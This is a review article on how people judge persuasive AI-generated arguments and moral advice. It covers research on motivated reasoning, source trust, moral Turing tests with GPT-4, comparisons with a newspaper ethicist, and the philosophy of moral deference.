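# How people judge persuasive AI-generated arguments on contested moral and political questions

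## Values, evidence and bias: the background

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write arguments on request, and people ask them moral and political questions such as whether abortion should be legal, how a city should police its streets, and how many immigrants a country should admit. These are contested value questions, meaning that informed people disagree on them partly because they weigh values differently, so facts alone do not settle them. Researchers run experiments in which people read a model's argument on such a question, or talk with the model, and then report what they think. In some experiments, called AI debates, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Most participants are paid volunteers on online survey platforms in the United States and Britain.

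These experiments draw on a debate that psychologists and political scientists have had since the 1970s over whether people weigh political evidence fairly. The earlier evidence came from students and survey respondents who read texts by human authors. The debate also applies to AI-generated arguments, because dismissing a well-made case for the other side counts as bias on one account and as good sense on another.

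### The parts of an argument

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether her city should pay for more police patrols, and gets this (invented) answer:

> Extra patrols on the most violent streets reduce killings there. The people who live on those streets face the greatest danger in the city. A city's first duty is to whoever is in the greatest danger. The council should therefore fund the patrols.

The first two sentences are factual premises, which crime statistics and policing research could support or disprove. The third is a value premise, which no statistic can confirm or refute. A reader who thinks a city's first duty is to treat all residents alike can reject it without being wrong about any fact. The conclusion, in the last sentence, needs both kinds of premise.

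The conclusion also depends on a second value premise, which the answer leaves out. Patrols mean that officers stop and search some innocent people, and the conclusion follows only if the lives saved outweigh that harm. This premise is arguably what people in the city actually disagree about, and a reader who checks only the answer's sentences will miss it.

Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, uses two statements about immigration to distinguish facts from values. Evidence can directly address the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens. The view that there is too much immigration to the United States may instead reflect concerns about fairness, scarcity, national identity or culture, and Goel expects such views to be much harder to change.

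### What judging well can mean

There is no established correct answer on patrols, so researchers cannot simply count how many readers reached the right conclusion, but some standards still apply.

One standard for judging an argument well is accuracy about its factual premises. Whether extra patrols reduce killings is a question of fact, and a reader who accepts an invented statistic about it has judged badly, whichever side she ends up on.

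Another is to hold welcome and unwelcome conclusions to the same standard. A reader can ask herself whether she would have accepted a study with the same method if it had found the opposite. Formal logic is a rare case where researchers can check this against a right answer. In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), participants judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms, which are short logical arguments, followed from their premises, regardless of whether any of the statements were true. Participants' political ideology affected their judgments of syllogisms with political content but not of the others. Bonus payments for correct answers did not remove the effect. So at least some of the unevenness in how people treat political arguments is error, and wanting to be right is not enough to correct it.

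Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated reader is 80% sure of each of a set of factual claims, about 80% of them turn out to be true. This standard applies strictly only to an argument's factual premises. A looser version applies to the conclusion. A reader should be no surer that the council ought to fund the patrols than she is of the least certain premise her conclusion depends on.

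The last standard is stability under reflection. A good verdict is one the reader still holds after hearing the best reply and seeing what her value premise would commit her to in other cases. Philosophers call the process of adjusting principles and particular verdicts to each other reflective equilibrium. Experiments capture little of this process. A survey a month later can show that a view has lasted, but views can also last without any reflection.

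In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo review research on people's own "ethics of belief" and find that people differ in how far they endorse impartiality, or the rule that belief should follow evidence. In some cases people approve of biased thinking. A reader who judges her own side's argument leniently may not see that as a lapse.

### Motivated reasoning

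Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants, for example by attacking unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones. In the founding experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 Stanford undergraduates two fabricated studies of capital punishment. One reported that the death penalty deters murder, the other that it does not. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it, and the researchers had picked them from a class survey of 151 because their views were strong and consistent. For each study, the students saw a card with the result, then read the method and criticisms of it, and rated the study from −8 to 8.

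Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study above the anti-deterrence study, by 3.1 points for how well it was conducted and 3.2 for how convincing it was. Opponents preferred the anti-deterrence study, by 1.8 and 2.2 points. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. When the students were asked how their views had changed, supporters reported a shift of 1.5 points in favour of the death penalty and opponents a shift of 1.7 points against it, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence. The study became famous for this apparent divergence, which the researchers called attitude polarization.

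In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, from the goal of reaching a particular one. People with the second goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find support for it. Their bias affects how they search for that support. For example, someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university remembers her successes more readily than her failures, and does not notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted a different conclusion. If Kunda is right that people need a justification that looks respectable, a chatbot that will write one for any conclusion could weaken the main constraint on wishful thinking. This is an inference from her theory, and she did not test it.

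Kunda also collected evidence on what reduces bias. For example, people relied less on first impressions and stereotypes when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they were told this before they saw the information.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for the mechanism using real arguments about gun control and affirmative action, taken from parties and pressure groups such as the National Rifle Association. Their participants were students in introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University, 126 in one study and 136 in the next. Each student rated four arguments for and four against, and was repeatedly told to set feelings aside and be as objective as possible.

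It did not work for the students with the strongest views or the most political knowledge, who still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent four to seven seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, an increase of 25 to 50%. In the second study the students wrote down their thoughts, and their responses to arguments they disagreed with were almost entirely attacks. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people scrutinize such arguments for longer, refute them more and rate them lower. When Taber and Lodge let students choose what to read from a board of labelled sources, the most knowledgeable took 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side.

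Students with little knowledge or weak views showed little or none of the rating bias. Taber and Lodge's explanation is that knowledge gives people more material for arguing against claims they dislike. In *Bayesian or biased?*, by contrast, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, came closer to an unbiased benchmark when they updated their political beliefs. Both results could be right, because political knowledge and the inclination to stop and think are different traits.

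Taber and Lodge trace the bias to feeling. They call political names and ideas "hot" because feelings about them come to mind before facts do. People recall that they like or dislike Hillary Clinton before they recall that she was a senator, and that feeling steers the reasoning that follows. This is affect-driven judgment, in which people reach a verdict from an immediate feeling about the conclusion, the wording or the source, and supply reasons afterwards. For moral questions, the standard statement of this view is Jonathan Haidt's 2001 article *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. Haidt held that a moral verdict usually arrives as a quick intuition, which people then use reasoning to defend. In his best-known example, people continue to condemn a taboo but supposedly harmless act after they have run out of reasons. He accepted that argument can change a verdict, since someone else's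 words can set off a new intuition. Critics answered that people may have a good reason they cannot state. For example, they may not believe that the act in the story was harmless.

In the Stony Brook experiments, many of the students' written thoughts were bare statements of liking or disliking, which fits the theory that feeling comes first. But the researchers did not vary what anybody felt, so that claim rests more on the theory than on these data. Kunda describes an older form of the same worry. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people may draw flattering conclusions, even without wishing to reach them, because their existing beliefs make those conclusions look more plausible.

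### Measuring a change of mind

The claim that fair evidence drives people further apart is about attitude change, which is how far a person's stated agreement moves after an argument. Researchers usually measure it in points on a 0 to 100 scale and compare it with the change in a control group. If support for extra patrols rises from 50 to 56 among people who read the chatbot's answer, and from 50 to 52 among people who read a text about gardening, the argument's effect is 4 points. The comparison is needed because answers drift when people face the same question twice, since they have thought about it in the meantime or guessed what the researchers hope to see. If researchers assign the texts at random, the drift should be about the same in both groups, so subtracting the control group's change removes it. Using the gardening text as the control measures the effect of the whole argument.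 If the control group instead read the same argument under a different author's name, the difference would measure only the effect of the name.

Lord and colleagues had no control group, since all 48 students read both reports. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 online participants in 2014. The results closely matched the original, except that people reported larger shifts. Guess and Coppock then added a control group.

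| Participants | Found the pro-deterrence study better conducted by | Found it more convincing by | Self-reported shift towards the death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 (24) | 3.1 | 3.2 | +1.5 |
| Opponents, 1979 (24) | −1.8 | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| Supporters, 2014 (50) | 3.2 | 4.1 | +2.6 |
| Opponents, 2014 (68) | −2.8 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

The 118 were one group in a larger experiment that randomly assigned how many reports for and against deterrence each person read. Comparisons between the assigned groups showed that beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. On a seven-point scale, each report in favour of deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 points, although liberals leaned against the death penalty. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief by 0.50 points. The results for the minimum wage were even clearer. Videos in favour of a rise increased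 the hourly minimum that people wanted by about $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans, and videos against a rise lowered it by $1.38 and $1.05 respectively. One of the many estimates suggested a backlash, in a subgroup that cared little about gun control, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

This is parallel updating, in which people with opposed views move in the same direction but still disagree because they started from different positions. Coppock later argued that this pattern is general in the book *Persuasion in Parallel*.

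Earlier replications had already weakened the polarization claim. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found biased assimilation, and found polarization in the attitude changes that people reported. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that mixed evidence does make some people more extreme, but not often. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication found polarization when it compared attitudes before and after instead of asking people how much they had changed. Taber and Lodge, using a different design, did find polarization with a before-and-after measure. Among their most knowledgeable students, attitudes to affirmative action became 27% more extreme after the rating task. But that group had 44 members, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading arguments in between. The randomized comparisons deserve more weight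 on whether balanced evidence usually polarizes people.

Guess and Coppock's figures also show that factual beliefs changed more than support for the death penalty. The reports that raised liberals' belief in deterrence by 0.30 points changed their support by only 0.01. Among conservatives, the reports against deterrence lowered support by 0.26 points, about half as much as they lowered belief in deterrence. Readers can accept a factual premise and still keep their conclusion because it also depends on other premises.

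Biased assimilation, by contrast, has replicated well. It is a finding about perceived argument quality, which is how strong, fair or persuasive a person says an argument is. Guess and Coppock stress that perceived quality differs from attitude change, since people can update on evidence that they rate as poor. Opponents of the death penalty in 2014 rated the pro-deterrence study −1.5 for how convincing it was, yet reports of that kind raised belief in deterrence among liberals. Conversely, someone who already agrees completely may give an argument the highest rating and have no room left to move. An experiment that asks only "how persuasive was this?" therefore measures readers' opinion of the argument and may reveal little about its effect on them.

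### Trust in the source

Readers judge the arguer as well as the argument. Goel describes source credibility as depending on whether people see a source as knowledgeable and free from personal interests. Researchers study it by varying a source cue, or any information about who produced an argument, such as an AI label or a party affiliation.

Similarity-based trust is trust in a source because it seems to share one's opinions, identity or manner. Cohen (2003), in *Party over policy*, offers one account of why it matters, in which people care how well a policy fits their group's values. Partisans can work this out from the policy's features, but a party's endorsement lets them avoid that effort. Party cues have long been viewed as shortcuts of this kind, which implies that they should influence people less when people know more about the policy or think harder. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in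 *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, describe the results of earlier tests of that prediction as mixed.

Shared values are a better reason to trust a source on some premises than on others. Someone who shares my neighbour's values is a fair guide to what she would want the council to do if she had time to study the matter. Shared values are a much weaker reason to trust that person on whether patrols reduce killings, although a like-minded source has less motive to mislead her. A chatbot can imitate anyone's manner, so its apparent similarity to her is weak evidence that it shares her values or is reliable.

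### Two readers, one study

A small calculation shows how much trust can do. Take the factual premise that extra patrols reduce killings. One reader thinks it 80% likely, another 20%. Both then see a study that supports it, and the study's result is twice as probable if the premise is true as if it is false. That factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has a simple form when probabilities are written as odds:

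new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The first reader starts at odds of 4 to 1 (80%) and moves to 8 to 1 (89%). The second starts at 1 to 4 (20%) and moves to 2 to 4 (33%). Both reason perfectly and move towards the evidence, a pattern called parallel updating. Neither changes sides, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 56.

Now suppose the second reader learns that the police officers' union published the study. She distrusts the union, so she treats the ratio as 1.2. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 1.2:4, a probability of 23%. The gap between the two readers is now 66 percentage points, wider than before they read the study, even though both moved in the same direction.

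She could have reached her figure of 1.2 by reasoning correctly from her opinion of the union. Suppose an honest source would publish such a result two times in three if patrols work and one time in three if they do not, which gives the ratio of 2. A slanted source would publish it either way. If she puts the chance that the union is honest at 43%, the result has a probability of about 0.86 if patrols work and 0.71 if they do not, and 0.86 divided by 0.71 is 1.2.

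A third reader also starts at 20%. She has no view of the union but dislikes the study's conclusion, so she hunts for flaws until she gives the study a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and she too ends at 23%. She would have given the same study full weight if it had come out against patrols. An experimenter who sees only the change from 20% to 23% cannot tell the two women apart.

The obvious remedy is to show some people a study that favours their side and others a study with the same method but the opposite result. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this often fails because switching the result changes both whether readers want it to be true and how well it fits what they already believe, which is relevant to judging the study's quality. In the example, the first reader would see a 60% chance that an honest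 source reports that patrols work, and the second a 40% chance. The same report is therefore better evidence of the source's honesty for the first reader, even if neither reader has a motive to favour one answer. Designs that attribute identical information to one party or the other have the same problem, since a party's endorsement gives people information about a policy as well as appealing to their loyalty.

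This objection concerns what experiments can prove and does not show that readers are reasonable. The second reader's 23% is only as well founded as her grounds for doubting the union. Taber and Lodge concede that it makes sense to give heavy weight to a carefully formed attitude, especially when the new information comes from political opponents. They add that a person who distorts every new fact to support her prior view has stopped responding to the world.

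A 2024 experiment by Michael Thaler, summarised by Little and Nunnari (2025) in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, offers a better test. Thaler first found the middle of each participant's range of belief about a political fact, then sent a message saying the truth lay above or below it, so neither message should have seemed more believable than the other. People still put more trust in the one that moved them toward what they wanted to believe. This is motivated reasoning, because the design rules out the rational explanation, although real political arguments seldom come in so clean a form.

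Little and Nunnari's own test uses the order of information. A rational learner should reach the same conclusion whichever of two facts she sees first. But if party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, an endorsement should sway them more when it comes before the arguments than after. Using real US ballot propositions, Little and Nunnari found no such difference. Participants still rated reasons that fit their views as more persuasive, and their own party's endorsements swayed them heavily. The familiar signs of bias were therefore all present without the distortion they are supposed to reveal.

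In a second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those defending the proposition were about 7% more likely to vote for it themselves than those attacking it. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The authors conclude that an argumentative frame of mind may matter more than partisanship. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer resembles the participants in the first experiment, while someone who types rebuttals is closer to those in the second. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, that people argued back more after a warning that the chatbot was biased against their party.

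## Moral judgments and ethical advice by AI, rated against human writing

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot distinguish its answers to moral questions from a person's. Because a machine could fail this test by answering better than people do, they added a comparative version, which it passes if judges find its answers at least as moral as the person's.

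### The modified Moral Turing Test

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a form of both tests with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They used ten short scenarios, five in which someone does harm, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five in which someone only breaks a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human passages came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who wrote a few sentences on why each act was or was not wrong. Raters picked the best human passage for each scenario. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same question with a 600-character limit and kept its first answer. They cut phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sets because GPT-4 opened almost every answer with one.

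The 286 participants were American adults from the survey platform Prolific and resembled the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They read each pair of passages side by side, without any mention of AI, and compared them on ten dimensions: which they agreed with more, which seemed to be the work of a better person, and which seemed more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent, fair, compassionate, rational, emotional or biased. They could also say they had no preference.

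GPT-4's lead is the number of pairs in which a participant chose its passage minus the number in which they chose the student's. The lead averaged 2.96 points out of 10 on intelligence, 2.40 on rationality, 2.10 on agreement and 1.54 on trustworthiness. It was just over 1 point on virtue, fairness and being a better person. There was no reliable difference on compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers call the overall effect large, but their statistic reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4 more than how strongly they favored it. A participant who always had a preference would match the average lead on intelligence by choosing GPT-4's passage about 65% of the time.

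The researchers then asked participants who had written the passages. Only seven of the 286 guessed that some came from AI, while 153 thought undergraduates had written them. After learning that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, the typical participant picked it out about 70% of the time. When asked how they could tell, 70% mentioned word choice, 70% length and 58% how emotional the passage was. GPT-4's passages were in fact longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the human ones. But participants gave these reasons after they knew that AI was involved, so the reasons may be guesses about their own thinking.

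Both passages about armed robbery condemn the robber, so the ratings compare two explanations of a verdict that nearly everyone shares, not two sides of a contested question. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) included harder cases, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. The researchers collected answers from 30 people and from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, which predates GPT-4. Another 153 participants guessed who had written each answer, with a small bonus for being right, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older of the two models and 71% for the newer one.

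Participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones in dilemmas that require someone to do harm in person. Overall, though, they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who actually wrote them. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so the belief may have lowered agreement, or participants may have attributed answers to AI because they disagreed with them.

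### GPT-4 against a newspaper's ethicist

Student writing is a low standard for comparison. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The researchers chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have learned his answers. They also showed GPT-4 one of his replies as a style example, so that raters would compare the advice more than the prose.

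A pilot study in 2023 recruited 187 raters: 100 people from Prolific, 69 business students at the Wharton School, and a panel of 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). None of them knew which advice came from GPT-4 and which from Appiah. Some rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, and their ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah were about equal. The estimated difference was 0.11 points in GPT-4's favour, with a margin of error from 0.26 in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's.

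Other raters saw both pieces of advice and chose the one they found more useful. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Prolific participants chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and business students 51.3%, and only the Prolific figure differed reliably from an even split. The researchers assigned only 11 experts to this task, so the result is weak evidence about whether people trained in ethics prefer the AI's advice.

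In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues tested the later GPT-4o against the same column. According to The Decoder, their 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

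Meincke and colleagues then ran an experiment with 642 Prolific participants, who each considered five of the dilemmas in one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What they answered | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with sources named | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
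| Both pieces of advice, without sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

The researchers interpret the rise from 27% to 47% as a fall in algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to accept advice because an algorithm produced it. On this reading, people become much less resistant once they see how good the advice is. But the researchers acknowledge that the question also changed. Someone can want a human adviser and still think a particular AI answer is the more useful of two.

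The lower two rows of the table make a cleaner comparison, because the participants answered the same question about the same texts. The AI's advice did about 7 percentage points worse when the sources were named. The study estimates that naming the sources lowered the usefulness ratings of GPT-4's advice by about 0.15 points and raised those of Appiah's by about 0.24. Respect for a human expert may explain more of the drop than dislike of machines.

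In four dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading its advice than they had before reading it. These were less emotional cases, such as whether it is acceptable to move other people's unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear directions, while GPT-4 stayed abstract. Participants did not have to act on any advice, so the experiment measures which advice people prefer, not whether they would follow it.

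### Imitations of politicians on Question Time

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, moved the comparison to politics. They took 520 answers by 112 panellists on BBC1's Question Time, a television programme where politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. GPT-4 Turbo then answered the same questions in the role of each speaker, in about 200 words and a conversational tone. They gave it the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article as a guide.

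In June 2024 a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers, believing that all of them were real. They rated how likely it was that the named speaker had really said each answer (authenticity), how well it addressed the question (relevance) and how logically it flowed (coherence). Effect sizes run from 0, when raters favour neither version, to 1, when every difference between the versions goes the same way. Among raters who saw one answer at a time, the effect sizes favouring the imitations were 0.55 for authenticity, 0.82 for relevance and 0.84 for coherence. When raters compared the real answer and the imitation side by side, the effect size for authenticity fell to 0.28, and the other two stayed about the same.

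In another part of the study, the researchers put real answers under the name and biography of a randomly chosen public figure. Raters found these less authentic than the same answers under the right name, so they did not simply accept whatever they read.

Raters judged that about half of GPT-4 Turbo's imitations differed in content from what the speaker had said. The researchers read 50 of these pairs closely and found that the imitation took a different stance from the speaker in 13. If that rate holds for all the pairs that differed, GPT-4 Turbo attributed the wrong position to the speaker in around 13% of its answers. In another 14 pairs only GPT-4 Turbo answered the question, and in two only the speaker did. Part of the model's lead on relevance is therefore justified, since it answered the question more often than the speakers did.

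### Whether higher ratings mean better judgment

Authenticity is the only rating in these studies with a correct answer, because each response either came from the speaker or did not. On average, the raters got it wrong. The other ratings have no correct answer, and several things besides sound moral judgment could have raised them.

GPT-4 roughly matched Appiah, who writes for publication and can take more care than Question Time panellists speaking live in front of an audience. The studies used different measures, so they can only be compared loosely, but the results are what one would expect if readers were partly rewarding polish. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style.

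Length is part of this problem. A passage that is a quarter longer can contain another reason, so raters may prefer it because it is better argued or only because it looks more thorough. Herbold and colleagues ruled out length and spelling as explanations of their authenticity ratings, but not of the ratings for relevance and coherence. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo used a wider vocabulary than the panellists, repeated more words from the question and rarely used phrases such as "I think". They conclude that style did not affect people's judgments, but raters' preference for the imitations is also consistent with some of these differences having helped. For example, an answer that repeats the question's words could easily seem more relevant.

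Garcia and colleagues, however, found that length, typing errors and the use of "I" predicted who participants thought the author was, but did not themselves predict agreement. Style may therefore affect how intelligent an author seems more than whether people accept the author's moral judgment. That would fit the results of Aharoni and colleagues, whose participants favoured GPT-4 most strongly on intelligence. Meincke and colleagues controlled style more closely than the other researchers discussed here, but still say that they cannot separate the substance of the advice from its delivery.

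A rater who reads one answer also cannot tell whether the model would reach the same verdict if the question were presented differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts could change when the researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes experiments in which models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no", even when researchers rephrased a question so that "no" meant the opposite. Verdicts that depend on labels or phrasing make for poor advice, however well the model explains each answer.

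Most of the raters were lay people who saw a short text and could not ask follow-up questions. They may not have noticed an unstated value premise, like the one missing from the invented answer about police patrols. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and people in late 2026 use far more capable ones. Newer models may give better reasons or may only be better at sounding as if they do, and the ratings would rise in either case. The ratings are good evidence that ordinary readers do not find unlabelled AI moral writing inferior, but weak evidence about whether its advice is wise.

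### Whether the advice changes moral judgments

These ratings are not evidence of attitude change. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured that change directly in a preprint, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and another to argue from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

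To measure participants' own leanings, they used 20 dilemmas about doing harm and a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas the harm would do more good than it costs, so the two principles conflict. An invented example is hurting a prisoner to find a bomb that will kill dozens. In the other ten the harm gains too little, as when someone hurts a prisoner to find a stolen car, and both principles say no. The method turns a person's answers into two scores:

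utilitarian score U = share of harms rejected when both principles say no − share rejected when they conflict

deontological score D = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that bring too little benefit and five of the ten that would do more good. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which measures how far the benefits sway her. Her deontological score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, which measures how often she rejects harm when the benefits do not sway her.

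In the first study, 124 Prolific participants answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and then answered it again. Two weeks later, they answered alone again. The scores are on a scale where the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, is roughly 1.

Among people who talked with the deontological model, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was still 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked with the utilitarian model, the utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 two weeks later. In each group the other score hardly changed. These shifts were large for a single session, and about 70 to 80% of each remained after two weeks.

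This study had no control group that answered the dilemmas without AI, but drift alone could not have pushed the two randomly assigned groups in different directions. The second study, with 274 Americans, had such a control group. Relative to that group, the deontological model raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67.

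Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that participants had internalised the principles, but participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered what they had concluded with the model's help. The deontological score is also ambiguous, because someone who says no to every proposal gets the highest possible score, whether she follows a moral rule or just dislikes intervening. Bertram Gawronski, who helped introduce process dissociation to the study of moral dilemmas, later worked with colleagues to build a model that measures a general preference for inaction separately (*Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*, 2017).

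The same ambiguity affects the political results. Participants in the second study rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7, including abortion rights, the death penalty, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The researchers report that the deontological model, by raising deontological scores, reduced the support people said they would give each policy in a vote. The largest effect on agreement was a drop of 0.52 points for abortion rights. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any policy.

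These are indirect effects, which the researchers calculated by combining the model's effect on people's moral scores with the link between those scores and support for each policy. They did not assign the scores at random, so something else about the people with high scores could explain the link. A duty not to harm would give people a reason to oppose torture, but it is less clear why it would lead them to oppose gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues expected this pattern, on the theory that rule-minded people see any new policy as a moral risk and prefer to leave things as they are, but a general habit of saying no would produce the same result.

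Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the reasons given for moral advice contribute to its influence. In May 2023 they gave 1,269 people from a US online panel the dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Each person first read advice for or against pushing him, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Half the versions included ChatGPT's argument, and the rest gave only the recommendation. They attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

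| Source and form of the advice | Said pushing was right after advice to push | Said pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, but neither the argument nor the source had a statistically detectable one. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29), but the argument did not make them more likely to follow it.

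The people who followed the advice also rated it differently depending on its supposed source. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the source less moral authority but found the advice more plausible than those who thought the same words came from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people used the advice to escape an unpleasant choice and justified this to themselves afterwards, relying on the argument when they could not appeal to the advisor's authority. This explanation fits Haidt's account of affect-driven judgment, but the researchers inferred the motive from the ratings and did not measure it.

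The experiment had no group without advice, so the gap between the columns combines the effects of two opposite recommendations. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not recall who had advised them and what the advice was, which probably left the more attentive readers. Few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and a sentence from a chatbot would probably have much less effect on someone who has held a view on abortion for twenty years.

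### Moral deference

Many of these participants apparently adopted a moral verdict on someone else's word. Philosophers call this moral deference and disagree about whether there is anything wrong with it. Believing that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so seems odder than believing a stranger about train times. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), concentrates on cases where the person who defers already has the relevant non-moral facts. She asks why, if there are also moral facts, it should be odder to take those from someone else. The bridge dilemma comes close to this pure case, since the story supplies all the facts and the bare advice added only a verdict.

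In *What Is Wrong with Moral Testimony?* (2007), Robert Hopkins separates two possible complaints about relying on another person's word. One is that it cannot give us moral knowledge. The other, which he prefers, is that it can give us knowledge, but we should not rely on it unless we grasp the moral grounds ourselves. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), says the missing element is understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out the answer in a similar new case. Hills thinks this matters because people should act for the right reasons and be able to justify themselves to others. She does not object to seeking advice and thinking it through. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines an application that answers every moral question. He argues that a person who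 follows it may do the right thing, but that her belief is not rooted in her character.

Defenders of moral deference start from ordinary life. In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Karen Jones describes a man who is bad at noticing sexism and learns to trust women who are better at it. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people sensibly ask for moral advice when a case is hard or when they suspect that self-interest is biasing their judgment. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that if I know a friend judges such matters more reliably than I do, refusing to defer raises the risk that I will wrong somebody. He thinks I would then be putting my own moral achievement ahead of the people I might harm.

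These defences depend on having grounds to think the adviser reliable, and the participants who followed ChatGPT had none. It had advised both for and against pushing the stranger when the researchers reworded the question, but each participant saw only one answer and could not know this. Enoch's argument and Hills's therefore both imply that the participants had no good reason to defer.

A better model would not fully solve the problem, because it is hard to establish that any moral adviser is reliable. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath observes that we can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but a moral expert only against moral judgments, usually our own. The Ethicist studies have this limit, because a pastor or professor who prefers GPT-4's advice to Appiah's is comparing both with what she already believes. On a contested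 value question, people who disagree would judge different advisers reliable, and each would tend to trust the one whose advice fits her values.

This difficulty is one reason to want a chatbot that helps people reason instead of giving them verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes a proposal for one that would question users' assumptions and leave the judgment to them. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study had at least discussed reasons with a model, so some may have gained understanding in Hills's sense. Her account suggests testing this by giving people new dilemmas that depend on the same principle and asking them to explain their answers without the model.

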